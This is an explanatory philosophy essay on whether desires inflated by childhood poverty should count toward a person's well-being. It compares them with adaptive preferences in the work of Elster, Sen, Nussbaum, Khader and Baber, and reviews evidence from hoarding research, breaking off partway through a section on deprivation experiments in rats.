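# Desires inflated by early deprivation: should they count toward a person's good?

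## What is a desire inflated by deprivation?

An inflated desire is a desire for something for its own sake that is stronger than it would have been without an earlier period of deprivation. For example, a woman who grew up poor now owns her home, has a pension that will cover her old age, and has enough savings for any emergency she can reasonably foresee. She still wants more wealth for its own sake. If she wants it more strongly than she would have after a childhood without poverty, her desire is inflated.

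The American moral philosopher Richard Brandt discussed such desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he argued that facts and logic can show some desires to be mistaken. Piper, summarising Brandt in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists a drive to accumulate wealth that comes from childhood poverty, a drive for power from childhood powerlessness, and a drive for recognition from neglect.

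These desires interest philosophers because they bear on a person's good, or well-being, which is how well her life goes for her. Many philosophers and economists tie a person's good to what she wants, and give her stronger wants more weight. If they are right, growing up poor has increased how much another thousand pounds would benefit this woman. Some people find that hard to accept, though others would find it harder to tell her that one of her strongest wants should count for less because of her childhood.

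### Wanting something for its own sake

An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does not benefit her. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, so it does not lapse when a further purpose can no longer be achieved.

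Brandt offered a test for whether a desire is intrinsic. Sennett quotes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* from an earlier paper by Brandt. A desire is intrinsic if it would persist once the person had "bracketed, ignored, or put out of mind" any thoughts about the probable consequences of getting the desired thing, and any thoughts about the thing that are not part of its concept.

The woman can try this on herself by setting aside the holidays and nursing care the money would pay for, the help she could give relatives, the respect of her neighbours, and the relief she would feel on seeing a larger balance. The relief is easy to overlook. If she wants the money because it would make her feel safe, then she wants to feel safe for its own sake, and the money is a means to that, just as it is a means to a holiday. Any desire to be wealthier that remains is intrinsic. She doesn't have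 to set aside the thought that wealth is by its nature a power to buy things, because she can want to have that power without wanting to use it.

In practice the test gives rough answers. It depends on what would happen under a condition she may be unable to meet, because someone who tries not to think about being poor may think of little else. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, objects to Brandt's definition of rational desire mainly because it relies on claims about what would happen if things were otherwise, and the bracketing test relies on the same kind of claim. The test is more useful for explaining what it means to want something "for its own sake" than for finding out whether someone does.

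The history of a desire does not settle whether someone now wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines someone who has come to associate turning on taps with the pleasure of a cool drink so firmly that she now wants to turn on taps for no further purpose. For Hubin, the kind of desire depends on how it now relates to the person's other desires and beliefs, whatever first caused it. So a woman who first wanted money to pay the heating bill may now want it for itself.

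This matters because instrumental desires are easy to criticise. Hubin also describes an investor who wants to buy a company's shares because she expects a good return. If she learns that the shares are about to crash, she should drop the desire, since buying them would not make her money. Similarly, if the woman wanted more wealth only to avoid going hungry again, a friend could point out that she already has enough for that. The friend has no such reply if she wants wealth for its own sake. Sennett suggests that Brandt may have confined himself to intrinsic desires because they are likely to be the hardest to change by confronting a person with facts, so a method that works on them should work on other desires too.

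### Mill on the love of money

One might doubt that anyone desires wealth intrinsically. Money is the textbook example of a mere means, and a person who claims to want it for itself may not have thought carefully enough about what she wants it for.

The best-known reply is in chapter 4 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill grants that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy. Yet he argues that people often desire it for itself. As evidence, he notes that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and that it keeps growing while the desires money could serve are declining. If people wanted money only as a means, their desire for it ought to shrink as they ran out of things to do with it.

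Mill explains the love of money by association. Money so regularly brings people other things they want that they come to want money itself, and what was a means becomes part of the end. He thinks the same happens with power and fame, but money is the clearest case because, unlike them, it has no immediate pleasure attached to it. He doesn't regard the process as a malfunction, because life would have few sources of happiness if things that were at first indifferent could not become sources of pleasure in this way. He would tolerate the love of money until it does more harm than good to the general happiness.

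Mill relies on observation of himself and others, and gives no cases or counts. This is enough to make the intrinsic desire for money credible, and most readers can think of someone who has it, but it does not show how common the desire is. Mill also does not mention poverty. Association of this kind should affect anyone who has found money useful, including the child of rich parents, so it does not by itself explain why deprivation would make the desire stronger.

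The same chapter contains a rival explanation of the woman's behaviour. Mill distinguishes desire from will, and holds that people may keep pursuing a purpose out of habit after they have stopped desiring its object for itself. A woman who learned at ten to save every spare coin might still do so at sixty with no great desire for the result. So her saving alone does not prove that she has an intrinsic desire for wealth.

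A sceptic could also say that she wants the pleasure of being wealthy, and wants the wealth only as a means to that. Mill is vulnerable to this objection because he holds that people desire only happiness as an end, and counts money as a part of happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), found a "naked and glaring contradiction" between Mill's admission that people desire money for itself and his argument that pleasure alone is desirable because people desire nothing else. Moore's complaint damages Mill's theory of value, but not his observation that people desire money for itself. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop whom Heathwood quotes, offers an answer to the sceptic, which is that the very idea of happiness presupposes particular appetites that enjoy their objects. If the woman is pleased when her balance rises, that may well be because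 she already wanted it to rise.

### What "inflated" compares

Most people who want wealth for itself also want it for what it does, and the woman is no exception. Suppose that the whole strength of her desire for more wealth is 10, in units that are purely for illustration, since nobody can measure desires so finely. Of this, 4 comes from uses she still has for money, such as a new roof or a gift to a niece, and would vanish if those uses did. The other 6 is intrinsic. Suppose also that with the same temperament and a comfortable childhood she would have had an intrinsic desire of strength 2, by the ordinary association that Mill describes. Then early poverty has added 4:

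excess = present intrinsic strength − intrinsic strength without the deprivation = 6 − 2 = 4

The dispute is only about the excess, not her desire for the roof, so a critic who tells her that she does not need a new roof is addressing a different question.

The comparison is between the woman and herself under a different history, not between her and other people. A man who grew up rich might have an intrinsic desire for wealth of strength 9, well above hers, but it would not be inflated, because no deprivation caused it. The comparison is also somewhat vague, because "a comfortable childhood" could mean many different childhoods, some of which might have given her a stronger taste for wealth than others. For some people, there may be no definite answer about how much they would have wanted wealth.

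"Inflated" sounds disparaging, but the fact that deprivation made a desire stronger does not show that the desire is stronger than it ought to be. A child whose parents play music at home may care about music more than she otherwise would, and few people would call that a mistake. The comfortable version of the woman may even care too little about wealth, because she has never had to do without it. Whether the extra strength is an error needs separate argument. The same goes for the reduced strength of adaptive preferences, which people usually form by scaling their wants down to the options they have had.

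### Theories of a person's good

Whether the excess should count depends partly on what a person's good consists in. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories, and philosophers still use his classification. Informed-desire theory refines desire-fulfilment theory.

Hedonists hold that a person's good consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, more wealth is good for the woman only to the extent that it makes her life more pleasant or less painful.

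Desire theorists hold that a person's good consists in getting what she wants. On the standard version, getting it is enough, even if she feels no satisfaction. According to Heathwood, most or all desire theorists think that the stronger a desire is, the more she benefits if it is fulfilled and the more she loses if it is not. Heathwood also reports that they usually count only intrinsic desires.

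Informed-desire theorists look to what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts, meaning all facts except those about what is good or bad. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, she must also have the desire already. Giving her something she would want only if she were better informed satisfies no desire of hers.

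Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Their lists commonly include knowledge and friendship, and some also include autonomy, or self-government.

### Irrational, less good for her, or not to be helped

Someone who objects to the woman's desire might mean that it is irrational, that satisfying it adds less to her good than its strength suggests, or that other people should not help her satisfy it. These are different claims, but people often present an argument for one as if it established another.

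Brandt proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. A desire is rational, roughly, if it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman (1988) notes that this definition of "good" is close to those of Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. Showing that the woman's desire is irrational therefore shows that its object is not good in Brandt's sense, but anyone who rejects his definition needs a further argument to get from there to a conclusion about her good.

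There is a case for rejecting it. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Had he known, he would probably have lost the desire. Eating the pie is bad for him overall because of the allergic reaction, but Heathwood thinks it plausible that getting to eat a pie he very much wants is good for him in itself. Hubin argues similarly about reasons for action. A diner's taste for tripe might not survive repeated vivid thoughts of where tripe comes from, but that doesn't seem to be a reason for him to change his order while he still wants it. A desire might also survive full information without its satisfaction being good for the person. In a case that Rawls made famous, a brilliant mathematician wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Even if she is fully informed and no fact would change her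 mind, an objective-list theorist can deny that the counting does her any good.

Calling a desire "irrational" can mean that the person's thinking is at fault or that she has no reason for the desire. Parfit (2001) separates the two, holding that a person's reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of her desires depends on her beliefs. If Parfit falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. Likewise, if the woman falsely believed that her bank was about to fail, it could be rational for her to want larger savings elsewhere, though she would have no reason to want them.

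The pie example also shows that the harms of pursuing a desire should be considered separately. If the woman works every weekend to add to her savings and loses her friends as a result, she may well be worse off overall, but so would someone with the same desire and a comfortable childhood. The dispute over inflated desires is about how much satisfying the desire is worth to her before subtracting such harms.

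Whether something is good for her does not settle what anyone else should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that a person could hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people while strictly opposing interference in their lives. A financial adviser might think that more wealth will do the woman no good and still owe her his best advice on how to get it. Her brother could also be right to refuse her help with something that would benefit her fully, if he had a hundred pounds to give away and a neighbour who could not pay for food.

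### How much to discount

To discount a desire is to give it less weight than its felt strength, or none, when judging a person's good. The woman's intrinsic desire for wealth counts at its present strength, 6 in the illustration, if it gets full weight, and at 0 if it gets none. If it counts at 0, more wealth is good for her only through its effects.

Reduced weight covers everything in between, and critics can arrive at it in different ways. A critic who objects only to the effect of poverty would subtract the excess and count the desire at 2, the strength it would have had without that effect. Another might think that early poverty casts some doubt on the whole desire, and count it at half strength, or 3. Subtracting the excess requires an estimate of what she would have wanted after another childhood. Halving avoids that estimate, but its proponent has to explain why a half is the right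 fraction.

Even someone who gives the desire itself no weight has to count the unhappiness it can cause. Mill observes that a person who loves money is unhappy when he fails to get it. If the woman lies awake because her savings have stopped growing, the worry and lost sleep are bad for her.

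## How do inflated desires differ from desires scaled down to fit?

Philosophers and economists have written far more about people who came to want less because of hardship than about people who came to want more. Many of them refuse to take the scaled-down desires, called adaptive preferences, as a guide to a person's good. Whether their arguments also apply to inflated desires depends on what is wrong with an adaptive preference, and the main writers disagree about that.

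### Sour grapes and forbidden fruit

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term. He starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, who doesn't want them. But the fox rejects them only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his rejection is a poor reason for giving them to someone else.

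On Elster's account, adaptive preferences, or "sour grapes", come from a causal process that works "behind my back". Wanting many things one cannot have creates tension, which a drive relieves without the person deciding anything. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone recognizes that she is frustrated, understands why, and tries to change her wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thinks the results often differ too. Sour grapes usually leads people to devalue what is out of reach, while character planners try to appreciate what is within reach. Sour grapes also tends to overshoot, making people meeker than their situation requires. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two by coherence instead, arguing that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not.

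We usually can't observe how a want formed, so Elster looks for outward signs. The more options a person has, and the further her wants go beyond them, the less likely it is that her options shaped her wants. By these signs, the wants of the woman with the savings seem independent of her options, because she has plenty of options and wants more than any of them would give her. As a child she could not have had wealth, and sour grapes would have led her to think little of it. But we can use these signs only to detect wants that have shrunk. Elster says that a want which is not adaptive may still be produced by other "disreputable psychic mechanisms".

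Elster also proposes, tentatively, that a change in someone's options should never reverse her ranking of two things. The fox may stop caring about grapes, but he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside he ranks being a guard above even being free. One could extend this condition to compare the woman's actual childhood with a comfortable one. Suppose she wants a free weekend at strength 4. After her actual childhood she wants wealth at strength 6, so she gives up the weekend for it. After a comfortable childhood she would have wanted wealth only at strength 2 and kept the weekend. This reversal need not be a fault, though, because Elster welcomes changes of preference that come from learning, and poverty may have taught her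 something about money.

Elster does discuss an opposite of sour grapes, which he calls counteradaptive preference and illustrates with the saying that forbidden fruit is sweet. Someone who prefers London while living in Paris, and Paris while living in London, has such preferences. He takes an extreme case from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a person obsessed with novelty ruins himself through a series of apparent improvements. With two goods, the amounts might run as follows:

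(1/2, 3/2) → (3/4, 1/2) → (1/4, 3/4) → (3/8, 1/4)

Each exchange increases the scarcer good by half, which the person regards as a gain, but cuts the more plentiful one to a third. After three exchanges he has less of both goods than he started with.

The woman's desire resembles a counteradaptive one in that poverty put wealth out of her reach and she came to want it more. But a counteradaptive desire shifts to something else when its object becomes available. If hers did, she would have lost interest in money once she had it, and would now long for whatever she is short of, such as free time. Perhaps she only ever wants money she does not yet have. That would make her more like von Weizsäcker's obsessive, but it would also mean that she cared little for the money she already had, whereas someone who loves money in Mill's sense is attached to possessing it.

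Her case is closer to addiction, which Elster mentions only in passing. He distinguishes adaptation from learning partly on the grounds that adaptive preferences tend to change back when the person's situation does, while what is learned usually stays. Addiction can also be irreversible. The woman's desire has outlasted her poverty by decades, which fits either learning or something like addiction. Elster accepts that beyond a certain point the pursuit of material welfare becomes enslavement to "addictive preferences", but he says only that people in the early stages of industrialisation had not reached that point. His account therefore allows criticism of her desire but gives no way to tell whether the criticism is fair.

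### Learning to want little

The economist Amartya Sen is more interested in how scaled-down desires affect measures of well-being than in the mechanism that produces them. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his complaint that someone hungry, ill and without shelter can still score highly for happiness or desire-fulfilment if they have learned to have "'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies". A government relying on that score would conclude that this person needs no help. Sen concludes that neither happiness nor desire-fulfilment is an adequate measure of how well people are doing.

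The financially secure woman is in almost the opposite position. She has far more than the person Sen describes and may well be less satisfied. She still fits Robeyns's broadest description, of a person whose assessment of her own well-being is out of line with her objective situation. Robeyns illustrates it with two people in the same circumstances, one happy with little and the other, like the woman, much more demanding. Yet writers in this tradition worry almost entirely about the contented person, because contentment can hide deprivation, and the woman is not deprived.

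There is some evidence that deprivation scales wants down, but it is limited. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's work on the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that aspirations varied with socio-economic background and that, among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. David Clark, reviewing research in development studies, found "only limited support" for the claim that adaptation is widespread. Burchardt's finding can also be read in other ways, since a teenager from a poor family may leave school because she wants a wage. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which concerns young people who turned down higher education, calls for a clear distinction between adapting the means to well-being and adapting its ends. A teenager who gives up on university may still want as good a life as before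 and have changed only her plan for getting it. The woman's desire, by contrast, is about ends, because money has become one of hers.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum says more than Sen about which wants people ought to have. Her list of central human capabilities, the things every person should be able to do and be, includes living a life of normal length and being able to play. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that many women have not wanted some items on the list for themselves, and argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. As Robeyns summarises her view, a preference is adaptive when someone does not want items on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want.

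Childhood poverty may well be an injustice, and the woman may save from unreflective habit, so her desire could have the kind of history that Nussbaum objects to. But wanting more wealth does not mean rejecting anything on Nussbaum's list. Her political goal is for people to be able to do the things on the list, whether or not they do them. A woman who spends her weekends working and never plays is still able to play if she can afford to take every weekend off.

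### Preferences that keep people deprived

Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines adaptive preferences by whether they are bad for the person. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, and the person formed it in conditions that were themselves bad for basic flourishing. She states her third condition in two ways. In one version, people might be persuaded to change the preference by scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. In the version that Robeyns quotes, we do not think the person would have formed the preference in better conditions. Khader denies that adaptive preferences must be irrational, unconscious, or a matter of disparaging what one can't have. She keeps her notion of flourishing deliberately vague, since people from different cultures agree more about its basics than about its details.

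Khader's category includes several types. In selective value distortion, someone fails to want her own good in some respects while wanting it in others. For example, a mother might insist on a doctor for her children but think her own illness isn't worth the fee. Khader thinks this is much more typical of deprived people than a general failure to want what is good for them. In a forced trade-off, someone accepts one harm because her options are so limited that avoiding it would mean losing something else she needs.

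The woman's desire meets Khader's second condition, because she formed it in bad circumstances. It probably does not meet the first. Wanting more wealth is consistent with basic flourishing for someone who is well fed and securely housed, and it does nothing to perpetuate a deprivation that ended long ago. The answer could change if she worked herself into serious illness. The third condition is awkward to apply in either version. If the test is whether she could be persuaded to change the desire, the result depends on how she would respond to discussion. If the test is what she would have desired in better circumstances, she would still have had an intrinsic desire for wealth after a comfortable childhood, at strength 2 in the illustration. Khader's wording covers whether a person would have had a preference at all, but a critic of inflated desires needs to cover preferences she would have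 had more weakly.

Khader also argues against defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. On procedural theories, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person formed it or how she relates to it. Khader considers three such theories and rejects each as implausible, unsuited to development work, or morally objectionable. On substantive theories, autonomy also depends on what the person prefers. Khader fears that applying these theories would mean urging people to abandon their whole system of values. Calling someone non-autonomous also treats her attitudes as the problem, when much of the problem is the deprivation around her.

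A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this infers what adaptive preferences are from what it would be kind or useful to tell people. The objection is fair if the question is whether people with such preferences lack autonomy, since they might lack it even if telling them so did harm. It has less force against Khader's choice of a definition for development workers, who need a category they can act on without insulting the people they hope to help. The two approaches are also compatible, since a definition could require both a failure of autonomy and a conflict with basic flourishing.

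If the trouble with sour grapes is that the desire formed without the person's awareness or control, the same complaint might apply to the woman's inflated desire for money, since she never decided to love it. The question is then whether a desire's origin can discredit it. If the trouble is instead that the preference keeps people deprived, the case against adaptive preferences gives no support to discounting her desire.

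### Making the best of bad options

Forced trade-offs have attracted the most criticism. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the only way to keep the girl alive. It argues that paradigm cases of this kind are not adaptive preferences, since an adaptive preference should be a psychological trait. The reviewer of Khader's book similarly asks why one would call a preference adaptive when nothing is wrong with it and the person is merely choosing under bad conditions. Khader herself warns that outsiders often mistake a woman's best available choice for what she wants all things considered, and says that where a forced choice is rational, one should change the conditions rather than the preference.

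Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, goes further and argues that adaptive preference is much rarer than its critics suppose. One of her cases is Vasanti, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum interviewed and who stayed for years with a violent husband. Baber sets out what she takes to be Vasanti's ranking, from best to worst:

1. a home and basic necessities, with no beatings
2. a home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings
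3. no home or necessities, and no beatings

Vasanti stayed because she believed, with good reason, that the first option was closed to her. She got it when she left and her family unexpectedly took her in. On Baber's reading, she had chosen the best of what she thought was available and had never preferred abuse. Her choice was no evidence of how she ranked staying against options she thought she couldn't have.

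The argument depends on separating preference from desire. For Baber, a person prefers one thing to another if she is disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, whether or not she yearns for it. On this account, even the fox preferred the grapes throughout, since he jumped for them once they came within reach, though he had stopped craving them. Baber contrasts him with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who grew attached to their captors and refused help from officials. They did not seize the chance to escape, and she accepts that their preferences had changed.

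Baber gives a persuasive account of Vasanti but settles some cases by definition. If a preference is what someone would choose when fully informed, a woman who sincerely says she wants nothing better may still count as preferring something better. The survey evidence is also less clear than Baber suggests. In Nigeria, the share of women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many who said yes were reporting local rules, and that education and wealth made women aware of other ways of living. But the fall could also mean that many women changed their minds about how a wife should be treated. Khader admits that some people do not prefer flourishing, and treats them as the hard cases for her theory.

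Baber's objection doesn't help someone who wants to explain away the rich woman's desire. Unlike Vasanti, the rich woman has decent alternatives and knows about them, so when she takes paid work instead of a free weekend, her choice is better evidence of what she prefers. But her preference for more money shows little by itself, because nearly everyone prefers more money if they have to give up nothing for it. Baber says that she herself would like limitless wealth and complete idleness, and turns down extra teaching because she can't have both. The rich woman differs in how much she would give up for another thousand pounds. Since Baber distrusts intuitions about the strength of desires and works with rankings, a poor childhood would matter in her account only where it changed how the woman ranked her options.

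### Four test cases

Other cases show more clearly how the definitions differ. A contented ascetic owns very little and wants no more. A man who once went hungry still keeps his cellar full of food, though he is now secure. A businessman has lost a fortune and cannot stop wanting it back. A woman who has always been poor wants money badly.

| Case | Sour grapes | Learned to want little | At odds with basic flourishing | Inflated |
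|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented ascetic | Only if the contentment arose behind her back | Only if she is deprived and resigned to it | Only if she goes without basics and formed the preference in bad conditions | No |
| Secure man who hoards food | No | No | No, unless the hoarding harms him seriously | Only if he wants the food for its own sake |
| Businessman who lost a fortune | No | No | No | Only if a period of deprivation strengthened the desire |
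| Woman who is still poor | No | No | No | Possibly, but only in part |

Writers on adaptive preferences would judge the ascetic by different standards. Elster would ask how she became content, and would not object if she had trained herself to be, even if she lives in a hut. Khader, who warns outsiders against mistaking an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation, would ask whether the ascetic's life meets her basic needs. For Nussbaum, it matters whether the ascetic could have the things she goes without.

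The hoarder resembles the woman with the savings, but his case may be simpler. If he keeps the food only in case he goes hungry again, he wants it as a means to safety, and his desire is not inflated. Many people who hoard food probably do so only because they fear going hungry again.

The businessman wants something he lacks, and may suffer more than someone who never had it. But if he got his taste for wealth from years of luxury, it comes from earlier plenty rather than deprivation. If he then spent several years in poverty after the crash and came out caring more about wealth for itself than before, those years would have inflated his desire. Poverty can inflate a desire in adulthood as well as in childhood.

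A critic of inflated desires most needs to get the case of the woman who is still poor right. She wants money mostly for food, rent and medicine, and the strength of her desire is a good guide to how much she needs them. Years of poverty may also have given her an intrinsic desire for wealth, and that part could be inflated. But anyone who discounted her whole desire because she has long been poor would be ignoring her current needs, including hunger. Elster scorns the idea that striving for more material welfare is suspect from the outset.

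### The direction of error reverses

If we measure a person's good by the present strength of her desires, we will understate what she needs when she has scaled those desires down. When early deprivation has inflated her desire for wealth, the same measure will overstate how much she would gain from more of it, if the extra strength is a mistake.

A benefactor might have to choose between adding to the secure woman's wealth and paying for another woman's medical treatment. The secure woman wants more wealth for its own sake at strength 6. The other woman has gone without treatment for so long that she wants to be healthy only at strength 3, although she would want it at strength 8 if she had not learned to expect so little. These figures are again illustrative.

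| | Present strength | Strength without the distortion | Error in the present strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wealth for the secure woman | 6 | 2, if the excess is a distortion | +4 |
| Health for the deprived woman | 3 | 8 | −5 |

If the benefactor takes both desires at face value, he should favour wealth for the secure woman, by 6 to 3. If he corrects both, he should favour health for the other woman, by 8 to 2. Both errors favour someone who has escaped deprivation over someone who has not. In this example, correcting only the scaled-down desire is enough to change the answer, since 8 is also more than 6. So a person can accept the complaint about adaptive preferences, and act on it, without deciding whether inflated desires should count in full.

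People also have more reason to resent a correction for an inflated desire than for a scaled-down one. Correcting for a scaled-down desire usually means offering someone more than she asks for, which she can turn down. Correcting for an inflated one means giving the woman less than she asks for, on the ground that she would not benefit as much as she thinks, and a mistake would deprive her of something she wants.

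An offer can also help to show whether someone has scaled her desires down. If a woman who never complained about dirty water uses the clean supply as soon as it arrives, that is some evidence that she would have preferred it all along, as Baber maintains. Offering the secure woman another thousand pounds would not show whether her desire is inflated, because almost anyone would take the money.

Elster also notices that people who lose their adaptive preferences may become less happy. He imagines a population that industrialisation has made more ambitious and more frustrated, so that its total satisfaction is lower than before, though nobody would now choose to go back. He thinks the gain in autonomy can still make the change worthwhile. Losing counteradaptive preferences involves no such conflict, because it makes people both freer and more satisfied. The same might be true of the woman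 if her love of money does work like an addiction. If it is something she values and enjoys, losing it could deprive her of a source of happiness.

Both kinds of error can occur in one person. Growing up poor might leave the woman wanting money too much and the things it buys too little, so that she adds to her savings every month but thinks a winter coat for herself is an extravagance. Her reluctance to buy the coat would resemble what Khader calls selective value distortion, though it would be milder if she is warm enough without one. She would be better off wanting the coat more, but a friend who noticed only her saving might tell her to want less.

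## How could early scarcity strengthen a desire?

Growing up poor might have made the woman want wealth more in at least four ways. Money may have become attractive because it so often brought relief. She may still believe she is unsafe without large reserves. Wealth may make up for respect or affection she missed as a child. Or repeated shortage may have made her want money more without making her enjoy it more. Several of these could be true at once, but only some would give her an intrinsic desire. New information should also weaken some of the resulting desires more than others.

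### Money and relief

Suppose that when the woman was eight, her family's heating ran on a coin meter. When the coins ran out, the flat went cold and stayed cold until her mother found another coin. After many such evenings, the sight of a coin cheered the girl up before anyone had put it in the meter. Eventually she liked having coins even in summer, when nobody needed the heating.

This is the association Mill described, plus an explanation of why poverty would matter. A child of rich parents also sees that money buys things, but it seldom relieves a hardship for him. If people learn more from a great relief than from a small treat, the poor child will become more attached to money.

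The resulting desire is intrinsic if money attracts her even when she expects no relief from it. Information should do little to weaken this desire, because it doesn't rest on a belief that could turn out to be false. She already knows that she can pay for the heating. Extinction, in which a learned response fades because the reward no longer follows, should weaken it. But more money hasn't made her home any warmer for decades, so anyone who explains her desire by association has to say why it has lasted. Perhaps money still brings her other things she likes, such as compliments on her good sense, and these maintain the association.

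Experiments on hoarding in rats give this account some support. Logan (2004), in *Laws of Learning*, summarises work by the psychologist M. H. Marx, who attributed hoarding to learning of this kind. Marx reported in 1951 that rats rewarded for hoarding while hungry later hoarded more on a full stomach than unrewarded rats. So what an animal learns while hungry can affect what it does once it has enough. This does not show that such an effect could last for most of a human life.

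### Never feeling safe

A poor child may also learn that money runs out without warning. Her father loses his job or a relative falls ill, and what looked like enough turns out not to be. She concludes that nobody is safe without large savings. As an adult she always keeps a lot saved, so she never finds out how well she would manage with less, and she has little occasion to change her mind.

If this is the whole explanation, she wants wealth only as a means to safety. An instrumental desire like this, however strong, is not inflated in the sense defined earlier. It should weaken if an adviser convinces her that her pension and savings would cover even a long illness. But information might instead support her desire, since people who have been poor may know better than their advisers how quickly savings can disappear.

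She might also accept the adviser's figures and still feel unsafe, just as someone on a glass floor can know that it will hold and still be frightened. In that case she wants the money in order to feel safe. The desire is still instrumental, but the figures will do little to weaken it.

Compulsive hoarders, who fill their homes with things of little value and cannot throw them away, often say that they might need the things one day. Andrews-McClymont, Lilienfeld and Duke (2013) explain in *Evaluating an Animal Model of Compulsive Hoarding in Humans* that therapists can challenge mistaken beliefs about how useful these things are. But hoarders have generally responded worse to cognitive-behavioural treatment than other patients with obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Either their beliefs are unusually hard to change, or the reason they give is not what keeps them hoarding. The woman does not have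 a severe disorder, so she may be easier to persuade, but people who defend a desire with a belief may keep the desire even after they learn the facts.

Researchers have also studied whether insecurity makes rats hoard, but accounts of the results conflict. According to Andrews-McClymont and colleagues, Miller and Viek (1944) frightened rats by putting them in a strange cage and found that they hoarded more. Bentley (1967), in *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding, Nest Building, and Avoidance*, reports that the same experiment found the opposite, and Logan's summary agrees with hers. Stamm, in *Hoarding*, likewise describes rats that hoarded only about a tenth as many pellets after a move to a strange cage. Unfamiliar surroundings therefore probably reduce hoarding. However, these experiments tested the effects of an animal's present surroundings, not of insecurity when it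 was young.

### Making up for something else

Poor children often lack respect and attention as well as money, since other children may look down on them and parents who work long hours may have little time for them. A girl who notices that people with money get respect may set out to become rich so that people will respect her too.

As described, this desire is instrumental, so it could weaken if the woman learned that people already respect her, or that being richer would not make them respect her more. She might be hard to convince of either, because people's opinions are harder to check than a pension statement.

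Compensation can also work by substitution. A child who cannot get affection may throw herself into something she can get, such as saving coins, and come to care about it for itself. She need not believe that the coins will bring her affection. Her desire would then be intrinsic, so telling her that money can't buy love would not address it. The desire might weaken if she found the affection she had missed, but because her life had changed, not because she had learned something new.

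The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm described a "hoarding" type of character who gets security from collected objects. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that psychologists have more recently linked compulsive hoarding to difficulty forming relationships, and that most hoarders live in social isolation. But the hoarding could cause the isolation, because many hoarders keep visitors out from embarrassment or for fear that someone will clear their things away.

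The evidence from rats has a similar problem. Denenberg (1952) reared rats in groups and found that they hoarded more when tested alone than when tested together. This looks like compensation for lost company, but the rats also ate more in a group, and Bentley reports that Denenberg himself suggested the eating interfered with the hoarding.

If the compensation account is right, poverty itself may matter less than what often comes with it. A neglected child in a wealthy house could grow up to want money in the same way, and a poor child with a loving family and plenty of friends might not.

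### Wanting more without enjoying more

People usually enjoy getting what they want, but they can come to want something more without enjoying it more. A smoker may crave cigarettes more as the years go by and enjoy them less. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge used this difference between wanting and enjoying to explain addiction. On their theory, repeated use of a drug makes parts of the brain respond more and more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it, so the addict wants the drug more although it gives him no more pleasure than before.

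Early scarcity might work in a similar way. When a family is short of money, any sign that more is coming is exciting. If shortages and windfalls alternate for years, a child's response to such signs might grow and then stay strong. As an adult, the woman would find the offer of an extra shift almost irresistible but feel very little when the pay arrived.

This pull would pass Brandt's test for an intrinsic desire, because it doesn't depend on what she thinks the money will lead to. It is still an odd desire, since she might experience it as an urge she would rather not have. Facts should have little effect on it. Learning that she won't enjoy the money could change her mind if she wanted it for enjoyment, but she never did. It might help her more to stop checking her bank balance every morning.

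Some evidence links hoarding to dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells and is central to Robinson and Berridge's theory. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that rats hoarded less food after damage to the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine cells lie, and that drugs which block dopamine reduced hoarding in people. But these results do not show that early scarcity makes the dopamine system more sensitive. An animal might also hoard less either because it wants the food less or because it expects to enjoy it less, so we can't tell from these experiments whether wanting and enjoying no longer matched.

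### Hungry infants and adult hoarders

Psychologists have deprived young rats of food to see what they want as adults, an experiment that would be wrong to do on children. Guerra (1973), in *The effect of preweaning infantile food deprivation on hoarding in adult rats*, describes the usual way to measure hoarding. The experimenter connects a rat's home cage to an alley with food in it, opens the alley for perhaps half an hour a day, and counts the pellets the rat carries home.

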